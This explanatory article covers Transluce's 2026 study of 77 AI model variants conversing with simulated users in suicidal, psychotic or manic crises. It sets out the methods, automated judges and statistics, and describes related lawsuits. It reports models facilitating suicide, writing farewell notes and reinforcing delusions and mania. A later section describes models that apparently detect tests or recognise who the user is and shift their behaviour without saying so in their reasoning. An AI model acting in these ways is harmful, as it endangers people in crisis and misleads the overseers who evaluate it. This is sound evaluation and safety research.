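# Transluce's 2026 study of how 77 AI model variants respond to users in crisis

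## What Transluce studied and why

On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, published an evaluation of how AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce instructed language models to write as users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and these simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of AI models. No real person in crisis took part. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide or helped a user towards it. They also reinforced delusions and mania much less than older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. However, most models still wrote fiction about suicide when details in the conversation suggested that the story was about the user's own death. In the rarer cases where a recent model helped a user prepare for death, it also mostly did so through a practical task,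 such as writing a farewell note.

Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems and builds open-source tools for analysing it. It launched in October 2024, according to SCAI's biography of Jacob Steinhardt, its co-founder and chief executive. Steinhardt is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI. Transluce calls the evaluation independent, though it had help from the companies whose models it tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it access that outside testers don't normally get, and OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymized descriptions of how people use their chatbots.

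The models came from eight developers: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. All of the models came out between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations contain more than a million messages in total, with roughly 20 messages per conversation and an average of about 650 conversations per variant. Transluce created 157 simulated users and used language models as automated judges to check each finished conversation for 14 behaviours, some harmful and some helpful. It also released the transcripts and the judges' results so that other researchers can check the scoring.

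### The clinical and technical terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life, with or without a plan. It ranges from a passing wish to be dead to a firm intention to die.

In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality. They may hear voices that nobody else hears or have delusions, which are false beliefs held with great conviction despite the evidence against them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes that aircraft over the house are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. In the reply that OpenAI presents as good, the model takes the fear seriously and also states plainly that no aircraft can do this.

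Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy. A person in a manic state may hardly sleep, talk very fast, feel capable of almost anything, and spend money or take risks accordingly. Mania is a central feature of bipolar disorder and can bring delusions, often grandiose ones. A manic person may come to a chatbot with a plan rather than a complaint, which makes an enthusiastic reply more dangerous than it would be for most users.

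People reach a language model mainly through a chatbot app or an API (application programming interface). A chatbot app, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a consumer product in which the developer adds its own instructions, filters and notices to the model. An API lets software developers reach the model directly, without the app. Most outside evaluators test models through the API, while most of the public uses the app, and results from one may not hold for the other.

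A model variant is a version or configuration of a model that Transluce tested separately. One model tested in two configurations counts as two variants, so 77 is not the number of different models.

### How many people this concerns

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, which reported on 27 October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Some users show signs of both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

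OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change these numbers a good deal. Rare events are hard to measure because even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count. For example, if 150 in every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others would flag 135 people correctly and about 100 wrongly. (These error rates are invented for illustration.) Its operator would report a rate of 0.235% instead of 0.15%, and more than two in five of the flagged users would be false alarms. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people at risk.

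The estimate also covers only ChatGPT, is more than a year old, and counts signs in text rather than diagnoses. It doesn't show how many of these people a chatbot harmed or helped. But even if the true figure were half as large, hundreds of thousands of people a week would be writing to one company's chatbot in a state where a bad reply could matter a great deal.

OpenAI published the estimate with a report on its own progress. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 scored 91% for compliance with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared replies found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI chose the conversations, defined a good reply and tested only its own models, so the results can't be used to compare ChatGPT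 with Claude or Gemini. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a single company's definition of a good reply is open to dispute.

### The lawsuits and the regulators

Meanwhile, courts are considering what may have happened in actual conversations. Everything in the following paragraphs about what a chatbot did is an allegation from a complaint, which gives one side's account.

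Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in San Francisco, where the California courts have grouped many of them into one coordinated proceeding. There were 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs largely accuse OpenAI of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas a plaintiff suing a service provider generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that the company's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, count as product defects.

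The Lebanese family in that report lost their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophical mentor, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy wrote about suicide. He also alleges that his son asked ChatGPT to help schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and that it did. If that is accurate, it closely resembles the failures Transluce still found in newer models, which tend to occur when a model treats the user's situation as a task to complete.

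Other complaints concern delusions. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a California man with bipolar disorder sued in July 2026, alleging that he told ChatGPT about intense delusions and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

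Google also faces lawsuits. The parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that she used Google's AI on a school computer to plan a possible suicide and her funeral, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Their lawyers filed the case on 4 November 2026 and give a fuller account in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). They say the girl began using Google Search's Gemini-powered AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. They allege that the chatbot diagnosed her with several severe disorders and coached her to hide her distress from her family, and that nobody at her school or at home received an alert. The claims include defective design, failure to warn and a breach of California's new law on companion chatbots. The case is now in federal court in California, according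 to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

State governments have taken a different legal route. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. He had already opened an investigation into the company and widened it to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The suit has ten counts under consumer-protection law and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026).

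On 28 September Uthmeier went further and asked for an emergency order. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes this as a request to halt ChatGPT's development. The summary in Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes a narrower request, to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

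Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately, but their complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. Their examples of harm include replies that promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it, and replies that encouraged paranoia and delusions. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

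Florida's suit and many of the private ones came before Transluce published its study, but the October and November suits came after, so they can't have prompted it. Transluce mentions the deaths and psychotic episodes that people have linked to older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, but its results can't establish what happened in any of those cases. By the time of the evaluation, the consumer apps no longer offered these models, so Transluce could test them only through the API, without whatever instructions and filters the app had when a plaintiff used it.

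### Why the users were simulated

The most obvious reason to simulate users is that it would be wrong to test a model on people in crisis when it might make the crisis worse. Researchers can let a conversation with a simulated user go badly without harming anyone, and then read it.

The other main reason to use simulated users is to compare models. If real chats from one chatbot contained more harmful replies than those from another, the model behind it might be worse. Or people in deeper distress might prefer that chatbot, perhaps because it is warmer, and bring it harder conversations. Real chats do not easily separate these explanations, since no two users have the same conversation. Transluce could test different models with the same simulated user, including models released two years apart. The match is not perfect, because a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so conversations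 that start from the same profile soon diverge. Transluce therefore ran its profiles repeatedly.

Simulation also avoids the need to find real crisis conversations, which are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. At that rate, a random sample of a million real messages, about the size of Transluce's whole collection, would contain about 500 such messages. That would be six or seven for each of the 77 variants, far too few to compare them. A company can search its own records for more, but those records are private. The Axios article *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce only anonymized patterns, not the chats themselves.

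Transluce also made many of its simulated users difficult on purpose. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that there will always be failures, and that the way forward is to anticipate them rather than wait for a perfect model. Easy cases are little help with that. But because of this choice, the percentages in the results can't be taken as rates among real users. If a model reinforces delusions in a tenth of the simulated conversations, the share of real users with delusions for whom it does so could well be lower.

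## How the simulated users were made

Each of Transluce's 157 simulated users started as a persona, a written profile of someone in crisis that covers the person's situation, condition, aims and way of writing. A language model took the persona as its instructions and wrote messages as that person. The model under test replied to each message, and the simulating model read the reply before writing the next one. Each conversation ran for about 20 messages, roughly ten from each side. Automated judges then scored the full transcript.

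The model simulating the user has the whole persona, but the tested model has only what the user has written so far. A persona can therefore specify that a user means to die while the messages only hint at it, and the tested model has to infer the intent from those hints, as it would with a real user.

Simulated users can react to a model's replies, which a fixed list of messages can't do. Someone who gets a warm reply to a strange idea may come back with a stranger one, and someone who is refused may ask for the same thing as a story. Sending every model the same list would cost less and give each one exactly the same test, but it would miss any behavior that depends on this back-and-forth.

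### What a persona contains

A smaller study from the same month, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), shows in detail how such a profile can work. For its testing method, SIM-VAIL, three psychiatrists on the team wrote 30 profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). Each user's aim is to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a close companion, agree that nothing is wrong, or treat an extreme state as admirable.

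The paper's supplement contains the full instructions. In one profile, a manic user dismisses warnings from worried friends or clinicians as overreactions and invites the chatbot to agree that the mania is only drive and ambition. In all 30 profiles, the simulating model must write naturally, steer towards the user's aim without stating it, and never mention the evaluation. It may express suicidal thoughts or paranoia but may not ask for methods or step-by-step plans. The team wanted any harmful reply to come from the tested model's own behaviour, not from an obviously forbidden request.

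These simulated users were also adversarial. They were instructed to try to bring about a specific failure, and the conversation stopped early if the simulating model judged that it had succeeded. As a control, the team wrote profiles of psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, such as someone putting off a difficult email who wants to hear that this is fine. The chatbots' behavior was significantly less worrying with these users, so pushiness alone doesn't explain the high scores.

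Transluce's study is far larger, but the basic design is similar:

| | Transluce | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 157 | 30 |
| Models tested | 77 variants | 9 chatbots |
| Conversations | more than 50,000 | 810 |
| Length | about 10 exchanges on average | at most 10 exchanges, median 8 |
| Conversations per user and model | about 4 on average | 3 |
| What the judges scored | 14 behaviours | 13 mental health risk dimensions |

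### How far the numbers stretch

Transluce ran an average of about 650 conversations per variant (50,000 ÷ 77), or about four for each simulated user (650 ÷ 157). The conversations may not have been divided evenly among users or variants.

Repetition is necessary because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Four attempts are too few to show much about how a variant responds to one user. If it behaves harmfully in one in ten conversations with that user, there is about a two-thirds chance that none of the four will include harmful behavior (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

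Averages over all the users are much steadier. With 650 unrelated conversations, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. But conversations with the same simulated user are related. In SIM-VAIL, repeated runs of the same user and chatbot got similar scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.75 (at 1, the repeats would be identical). In the extreme case where all four conversations with a user always went the same way, 650 conversations would carry no more information than 157, and the margin would double to about 4.7 points. Testing two variants on the same users makes the comparison between them somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, but a gap of two or three points could still easily be chance. The margins are wider still for behaviours that can arise only with some users, such as delusion reinforcement.

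### How risk builds up over a conversation

SIM-VAIL gives the best reason for running whole conversations. Its judge scored each chatbot reply for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10, and scores rose as the conversations went on. They rose more steeply with users in mania or psychosis than with other users. Scores also rose earlier and more sharply when the user wanted a close companion or wanted their extreme state glorified.

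Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute this to what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which an apparently supportive reply strengthens the process that keeps someone ill. An earlier version of their paper, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), gives some examples. In one, a manic user describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep, the chatbot responds enthusiastically, and the user takes this as approval and sleeps even less. In another, a depressed user talks about being a burden, the chatbot treats withdrawal from other people as understandable, and the user withdraws further. Either reply might be harmless to someone else.

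Some conversations stayed at low risk throughout, some became concerning almost immediately, and in others the chatbot responded badly and then recovered. A test of single replies would miss most of the conversations that worsened gradually.

The team also tried to show that the messages themselves caused the change. They found the first chatbot reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 and rewrote the user's preceding message more calmly. The chatbot's new reply was much safer. In a second experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a better one. Its later replies were less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later, though it averaged only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. So a single bad reply has some lasting effect, but what the user writes matters a great deal. The tested models will therefore look worse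 than they are if simulated users push harder than real people do, and better if they push more gently.

In the reports published with the paper, one peer reviewer raised two concerns about the rising scores. The first was that when a conversation ended early, the team carried its last score forward to the tenth exchange. This could exaggerate the rise, because a chatbot that failed might have recovered if the conversation had continued. The reviewer was satisfied with the revised paper. The second concern was that ten exchanges are very few, given that people in some recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

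Transluce's study shares that limit, since its conversations averaged about the same length. The parents suing Google over their daughter's use of AI Mode allege thousands of messages a month, and no simulated conversation in either study has nearly that many. If risk keeps rising after the tenth exchange, both studies understate it. Their results can't show whether it does, because a trend over ten exchanges may later level off or reverse.

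### What OpenAI and Anthropic supplied

Outside researchers rarely know how people in crisis write to chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic partly filled this gap by giving Transluce anonymized patterns from their users' chats, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more like real ones. Axios reported that the companies found the patterns by scanning chats over a set period. Transluce later released descriptions of the patterns as a dataset called MHUsage, which covers how people use ChatGPT and Claude to talk about mental health.

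Google DeepMind's role is less clear. Axios says Transluce worked with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to understand how people use their models, but Transluce credits only OpenAI and Anthropic for the usage patterns. So the simulated users are based on what people write to ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce tested Gemini and DeepSeek with the same simulated users, though people who use those models may write differently.

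Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes one way a company can share how people discuss suicide without sharing anything they wrote. The appendix covers a pilot with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Transluce was not one of the partners, and its data may have come through a different process.

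In the pilot, the researchers wrote a list of questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether Claude pushes back at any point. Claude then read about 250,000 conversations for each partner and answered the questions for each conversation. A computer counted the multiple-choice answers and grouped similar free-text answers into clusters, and Claude wrote a short description of each cluster. Anthropic dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, because a description of a very small group could identify someone. The researchers received only the descriptions and the counts.

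Anthropic added several checks. Partners first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Staff read every cluster description before releasing it, and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of them. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. The team identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

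This kind of sharing protects privacy but loses detail. A description might show that many users mention sleeplessness before despair, but not their exact wording, which is much of what a simulated user has to imitate.

The descriptions can also be too negative. Anthropic warned its partners that Claude sometimes assumes the worst when it summarizes conversations. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", Claude will find one, however small. Anthropic therefore strongly advised against using such questions to draw conclusions about harm. If the patterns Transluce received were also too negative, its simulated users could be more troubled than the people they represent.

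### Whether the messages read like real ones

In this field, "realistic" can mean that a simulated user's messages read like a real person's, that the set of simulated users resembles the real mix of users, or that the tested model behaves as it would with a human being. A study can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Transluce says it checked its simulated users with human labelling, automated diagnostics and the anonymized data from OpenAI and Anthropic. These checks are reasonable, but Transluce also used the companies' data to improve the users. If it used the same patterns for both, a good match with them is weaker evidence than a match with data it had held back.

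SIM-VAIL tested the wording more directly. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges, with an average realism score of 4.15 out of 5. They chose "reads as genuine" in 44% of ratings and "clearly artificial" in only 1%. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The clinicians knew that an AI had written the messages, and they had to judge whether they could imagine a real person sending them, not tell simulated messages from real ones. They also saw only one exchange at a time, so they couldn't notice a user who was believable in each message but changed implausibly over ten. Few were clearly mental health specialists, since 16 of the 27 gave no specialty and ten of the other 11 worked in family medicine, general medicine or anaesthesiology.

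A set of simulated users can also be too uniform even if each one is plausible. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), who built PSI-Bench, a test of simulated patients with depression, criticize earlier evaluations for ignoring how varied the patients' behaviour is. They also say the simulating model's own safety restrictions make depressed patients especially hard to imitate. A model trained to be careful about suicide may play a suicidal person too mildly or accept comfort too quickly. In SIM-VAIL, the simulating model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed all 30 profiles without any workaround, so outright refusal was not a problem, but it may still have played some users more mildly than their profiles called for.

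Scores can depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the nine chatbots tested, had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, when Claude models played both roles. When OpenAI's GPT-5 played them instead, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. That was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02 in the original test, so its ranking didn't change. Because the team changed both roles at once, it's unclear how much of the increase came from the new user and how much from the new judge.

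The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the effects of technology, argues more broadly that nobody has properly tested whether AI can simulate human users. It says a proper test would require comparing the simulations with a huge set of real chat logs, which outside researchers don't have. Transluce's usage patterns partly address this objection because they come from real chats, but they are summaries, so outside researchers still can't make the comparison the Center wants.

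### Whether the mix of users is realistic

Many of Transluce's simulated users represent edge cases, unusual or ambiguous situations in which a model is likely to go wrong. Transluce did not try to reproduce the real mix of users, so its percentages are not real-world rates. The University of Oxford gives the same warning about SIM-VAIL, which deliberately puts chatbots under stress.

Calculating a real-world failure rate would require the failure rate for each kind of user and each kind's share of real conversations. Even the share of conversations about mental health depends heavily on the definition. One analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, which epocrates summarizes, counted only those in which an identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem, and found about 1,300, or 0.21%. Most people seeking help are not in a crisis, so the share involving users in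 crisis would be smaller.

Which of two models looks safer can depend on the test's mix of edge cases and ordinary conversations. In an invented example, model A fails in 20% of edge cases and 1% of ordinary conversations, and model B fails in 10% and 3%. If 70% of the test consists of edge cases, A fails 14.3% of the time and B 7.9%, so B looks safer. If only 2% of real conversations are edge cases, A fails in about 1.4% of them overall and B in about 3.1%, so A is safer in practice. A large gap that appears across many kinds of user is unlikely to reverse like this, but a small gap might, so Transluce's overall percentages are a weak basis for a strict ranking. Transluce released its personas and transcripts, so other researchers can recalculate the results for particular kinds of user.

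OpenAI has tried the opposite approach, keeping the real mix of conversations but not simulating the user. On its alignment blog, researchers describe taking a representative sample of WildChat conversations and having a new model write only the final reply. They wanted to see whether the results could represent the model's behaviour with its own users. For a similar method it calls Deployment Simulation, OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from people who had agreed to let their data improve its models.

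This approach is better for estimating how common a failure is, but it has two drawbacks for studying crises. The earlier part of the conversation is fixed, so no user reacts to the new model's reply and the conversation can't gradually escalate. Crises are also rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Transluce's edge cases and a sample of real chats are therefore useful for different questions, and it would help to have both for the same models.

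### Whether models notice the test

A tested model might also detect that the user is simulated and behave better than usual. The Center for Humane Technology calls this a growing problem, since leading models are getting better at distinguishing tests from normal use. Simulated users could give themselves away, for instance, by mentioning symptoms too neatly or by returning to the same point however the model replies.

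Weilnhammer and colleagues checked whether any chatbot recognized that it was in an automated test, and found no case of this. But their judge could only assess what the chatbots wrote, and a model can change its behaviour without writing why.

Related research gives good evidence that models treat people differently according to who they seem to be. For *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, which Transluce published in early August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models an email address and a short background for each of 280 identities, some famous and some ordinary. The models did the same tasks for every identity, including responding to a set of requests that sounded potentially harmful. Claude Sonnet 5 showed suspicion toward Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 7.3 percentage points less often than toward an ordinary user. It showed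 suspicion toward the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often than toward an ordinary user.

Most of the effects were much smaller. For example, famous people in AI lowered Claude's confidence in its own predictions by only 1.4 points on average. More worryingly, recent models seldom mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. The older models among the 24 often did. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of cases, and the possibility of a test in 7.7%. For the latest GPT and Claude models both figures were below 3%, yet their behaviour still shifted with the user's name. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models and mentioned the user in 63% of cases.

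None of these tasks involved a person in crisis, and recognizing a famous name is different from recognizing a simulated user. Most people who write to a chatbot about suicide are unknown to it, so an invented person is probably a fair substitute in that respect. But the study shows that a model's failure to mention something is poor evidence that it didn't recognize it, especially in newer models. This weakens SIM-VAIL's finding that no chatbot recognized the test. That finding is also somewhat dated, because the newest chatbot in SIM-VAIL came out in September 2025, while Transluce tested models released as late as July 2026.

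The possible error matters most for comparisons over time. A model that detects a likely test will probably respond more carefully, so its measured rate of harm will be too low. If recent models are better than GPT-4o at detecting simulated users, some of the improvement Transluce measured might appear only in tests. Neither study shows that this happened. The recent models' remaining failures are slight evidence against it, because a model responding more carefully would presumably also refuse to write a farewell note. But a model could equally detect a likely test and still fail to identify the note as the part that mattered.

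## The fourteen behaviours and how they were scored

In Transluce's study, a behaviour is something that a judge can mark as present or absent in a finished conversation. Anyone with the transcript and a clear written definition, called a rubric, can decide whether the model reinforced the user's delusion, but they can't tell from the transcript whether the model made the user worse. Automated judges applied the rubrics to the conversations and produced more than a million results, or about 20 per conversation. Since there were only 14 behaviours, the judges apparently scored some of them more than once.

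Transluce's essay *toward a public science of model behavior* explains the approach. Tests of a model's abilities usually have a right answer, but there is no agreed right way to respond to a person in distress. Researchers therefore pick a behaviour that stands in for a wider tendency or risk, define it as objectively as they can, and have another AI system look for it. The essay recommends consulting examples of real model output when writing rubrics, because the examples reveal edge cases that are hard to foresee.

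Borderline cases are easy to find. Suppose a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. A model might answer that being watched must be terrifying, which accepts the fear and perhaps also the premise. Or it might suggest sleeping in a windowless room and never mention the aircraft, which treats the belief as true. Whoever writes the rubric must decide whether either reply counts as reinforcement, and a few such decisions could change a model's rate by several points. They affect comparisons between models less than the rates themselves, because the same rubric applies to every model.

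The percentages are also shares of conversations, not of replies. If a model had a 5% chance of showing a behaviour in each reply, independently of the others, the behaviour would appear at least once in about 40% of ten-reply conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A high rate can therefore mean that a model fails many times per conversation or only once in most conversations.

### What the judges looked for

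The main behaviours that Transluce discusses in its announcement fall into three groups. Some entries may cover more than one of the fourteen behaviours.

| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Endorsing suicide; facilitating suicide; giving practical help with preparing for death; reinforcing delusions; reinforcing mania |
| Helpful | Helping the user to reach human support |
| Disputed | Creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide; role-play about suicide |

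Transluce divides the fourteen behaviours by how much is known about them. Seven are clinically validated, meaning their effect on people in crisis is well understood. The other seven are exploratory. These are less clear-cut, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation. One is creative writing, which Transluce calls a grey area.

Transluce found the exploratory behaviours in transcripts, where researchers are most likely to notice a behaviour if some models show it fairly often. High rates for these behaviours are therefore partly a result of how they were found. Developers have also had longer to train their models against well-known failures, such as endorsing suicide, than against newly described ones, so it is unsurprising that recent models do better on the obvious behaviours. An average over all fourteen behaviours would mean little, because it would depend on how many exploratory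 ones Transluce added.

Using a separate judge for each behaviour makes it possible to record both the help and the harm in a response, whereas a single safety score would let one partly cancel the other. This is useful because a model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the harmful material anyway, a mixed response that Axios reports is increasingly common.

### The clinical working group

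Transluce defined and validated the behaviours with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts from organizations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line, which supports people in crisis by text message. Kelly Zuromski, a suicide researcher at Crisis Text Line, praised the depth and range of the behaviours and noted that an AI system can respond badly to suicidal thoughts in many ways.

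A group like this can identify which behaviours matter and where a rubric is clinically naive, but it can't guarantee that experts agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues against merging experts' ratings of AI replies into a single consensus, and recommends methods that preserve their disagreements and learn from them. Scoring behaviours as present or absent avoids part of this problem, because two clinicians can agree that a model wrote a farewell note for a user while disagreeing about whether it should have. But the disagreement still matters when anyone calls a disputed behaviour harmful, and the percentages can't resolve it.

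The choice of behaviours also limits what the study covers. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench, another test, with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), it says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and measured success by broad criteria fixed in advance. Transluce's study also concentrated on emergencies, as it simulated only users in crisis. A model could do well on all fourteen behaviours and still give poor advice about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. The criticism of fixed criteria applies less to Transluce's study, because half of its behaviours emerged during the work.

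### Checking an automated judge against clinicians

Automated judges are a practical necessity at this scale. A clinician who took ten minutes to read each conversation would need more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to read 50,000 of them. Transluce checked its judges with the same methods it used to check its simulated users. One was human labelling, in which people score a sample of conversations and researchers compare their scores with the judge's.

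VERA-MH, a similar test from the mental health company Spring Health, gives a good idea of how accurate such judges can be. So far it mainly covers suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that answers up to 35 narrow questions, one at a time. Most are yes/no questions about whether the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important. The questions fall under five headings: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do.

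Under each heading, the questions run from the most serious failing to the least. If the judge answers yes, the chatbot gets a rating of either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm", and the judge moves to the next heading. The chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge answers no to every question. In early versions the judge received the whole rubric at once, and the team couldn't tell why it had chosen a rating. The step-by-step questions made the reason clear and increased agreement among clinicians and between clinicians and the judge. But the judge stops at the first failing it finds, so it doesn't record any others under that heading.

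Clinicians then tested this method on 90 simulated conversations, as Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three language models each played ten user profiles in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of six licensed clinicians independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it, and the automated judge filled in the same form. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

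| Who was compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| Three other models as judge with the consensus | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| The four judges with one another | 0.78 |
| Each judge with itself over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

Pairs of clinicians who rated the same thing disagreed in about 17% of cases. If they had given the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed in about 72%. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second, which comes to 0.77 when calculated from the unrounded rates.

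The judge was roughly interchangeable with a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues treated it as one more individual rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it. Its 0.81 agreement with the clinicians' consensus doesn't mean that it was better than they were, because a consensus of three people is steadier than any one of them and so easier to match. The judge's very high agreement with itself is weaker evidence that its scores were right, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

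The most common disagreement among clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The rubric probably contributes to this, because a single serious omission is enough for the worst rating. In just over half of the clinicians' ratings on asking about risk, the chatbot got the worst rating because it failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. A judge checking only for encouragement of suicide would have missed these failures.

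Transluce's judges may be less reliable on recent models than on older ones. With GPT-4o as judge, agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but only 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. A model might judge its own replies unusually well, but the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o. In practice rounds, they had been less consistent about chatbots that wrote longer replies with more parts, so such replies may be harder to score. This is weak evidence, because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot.

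The check has other limits. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the ten profiles included nobody under 18, and the team has since changed the test. The clinicians and the judge used the same rubric, so their agreement shows that both could apply it consistently, but not whether the rubric measures the right things. Spring Health (2026) is still extending VERA-MH, and in September it invited public comment on a new rubric about harm from other people.

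Bentley and colleagues also had the clinicians assess the simulated users, with less encouraging results. The clinicians' estimate of a user's suicide risk matched the profile 72% of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they saw less risk than the profile specified. This supports the worry that language models play suicidal people too mildly. How openly the user talked about suicide matched the profile in only 37% of ratings, so anyone testing how chatbots handle veiled hints has to check that the users only hinted. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' writing 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.15 for SIM-VAIL's messages, although the two studies asked different questions.

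### What judge errors do to the results

Suppose that a judge catches 90% of the conversations in which a behaviour occurs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of those in which it doesn't (its specificity). These error rates are illustrative, not Transluce's. The rate that the judge reports is then:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%. In 1,000 conversations, ten would contain the behaviour. The judge would correctly flag nine of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 990, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. If the true rate is 75%, the measured rate is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.02, or 68%.

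| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 68% |

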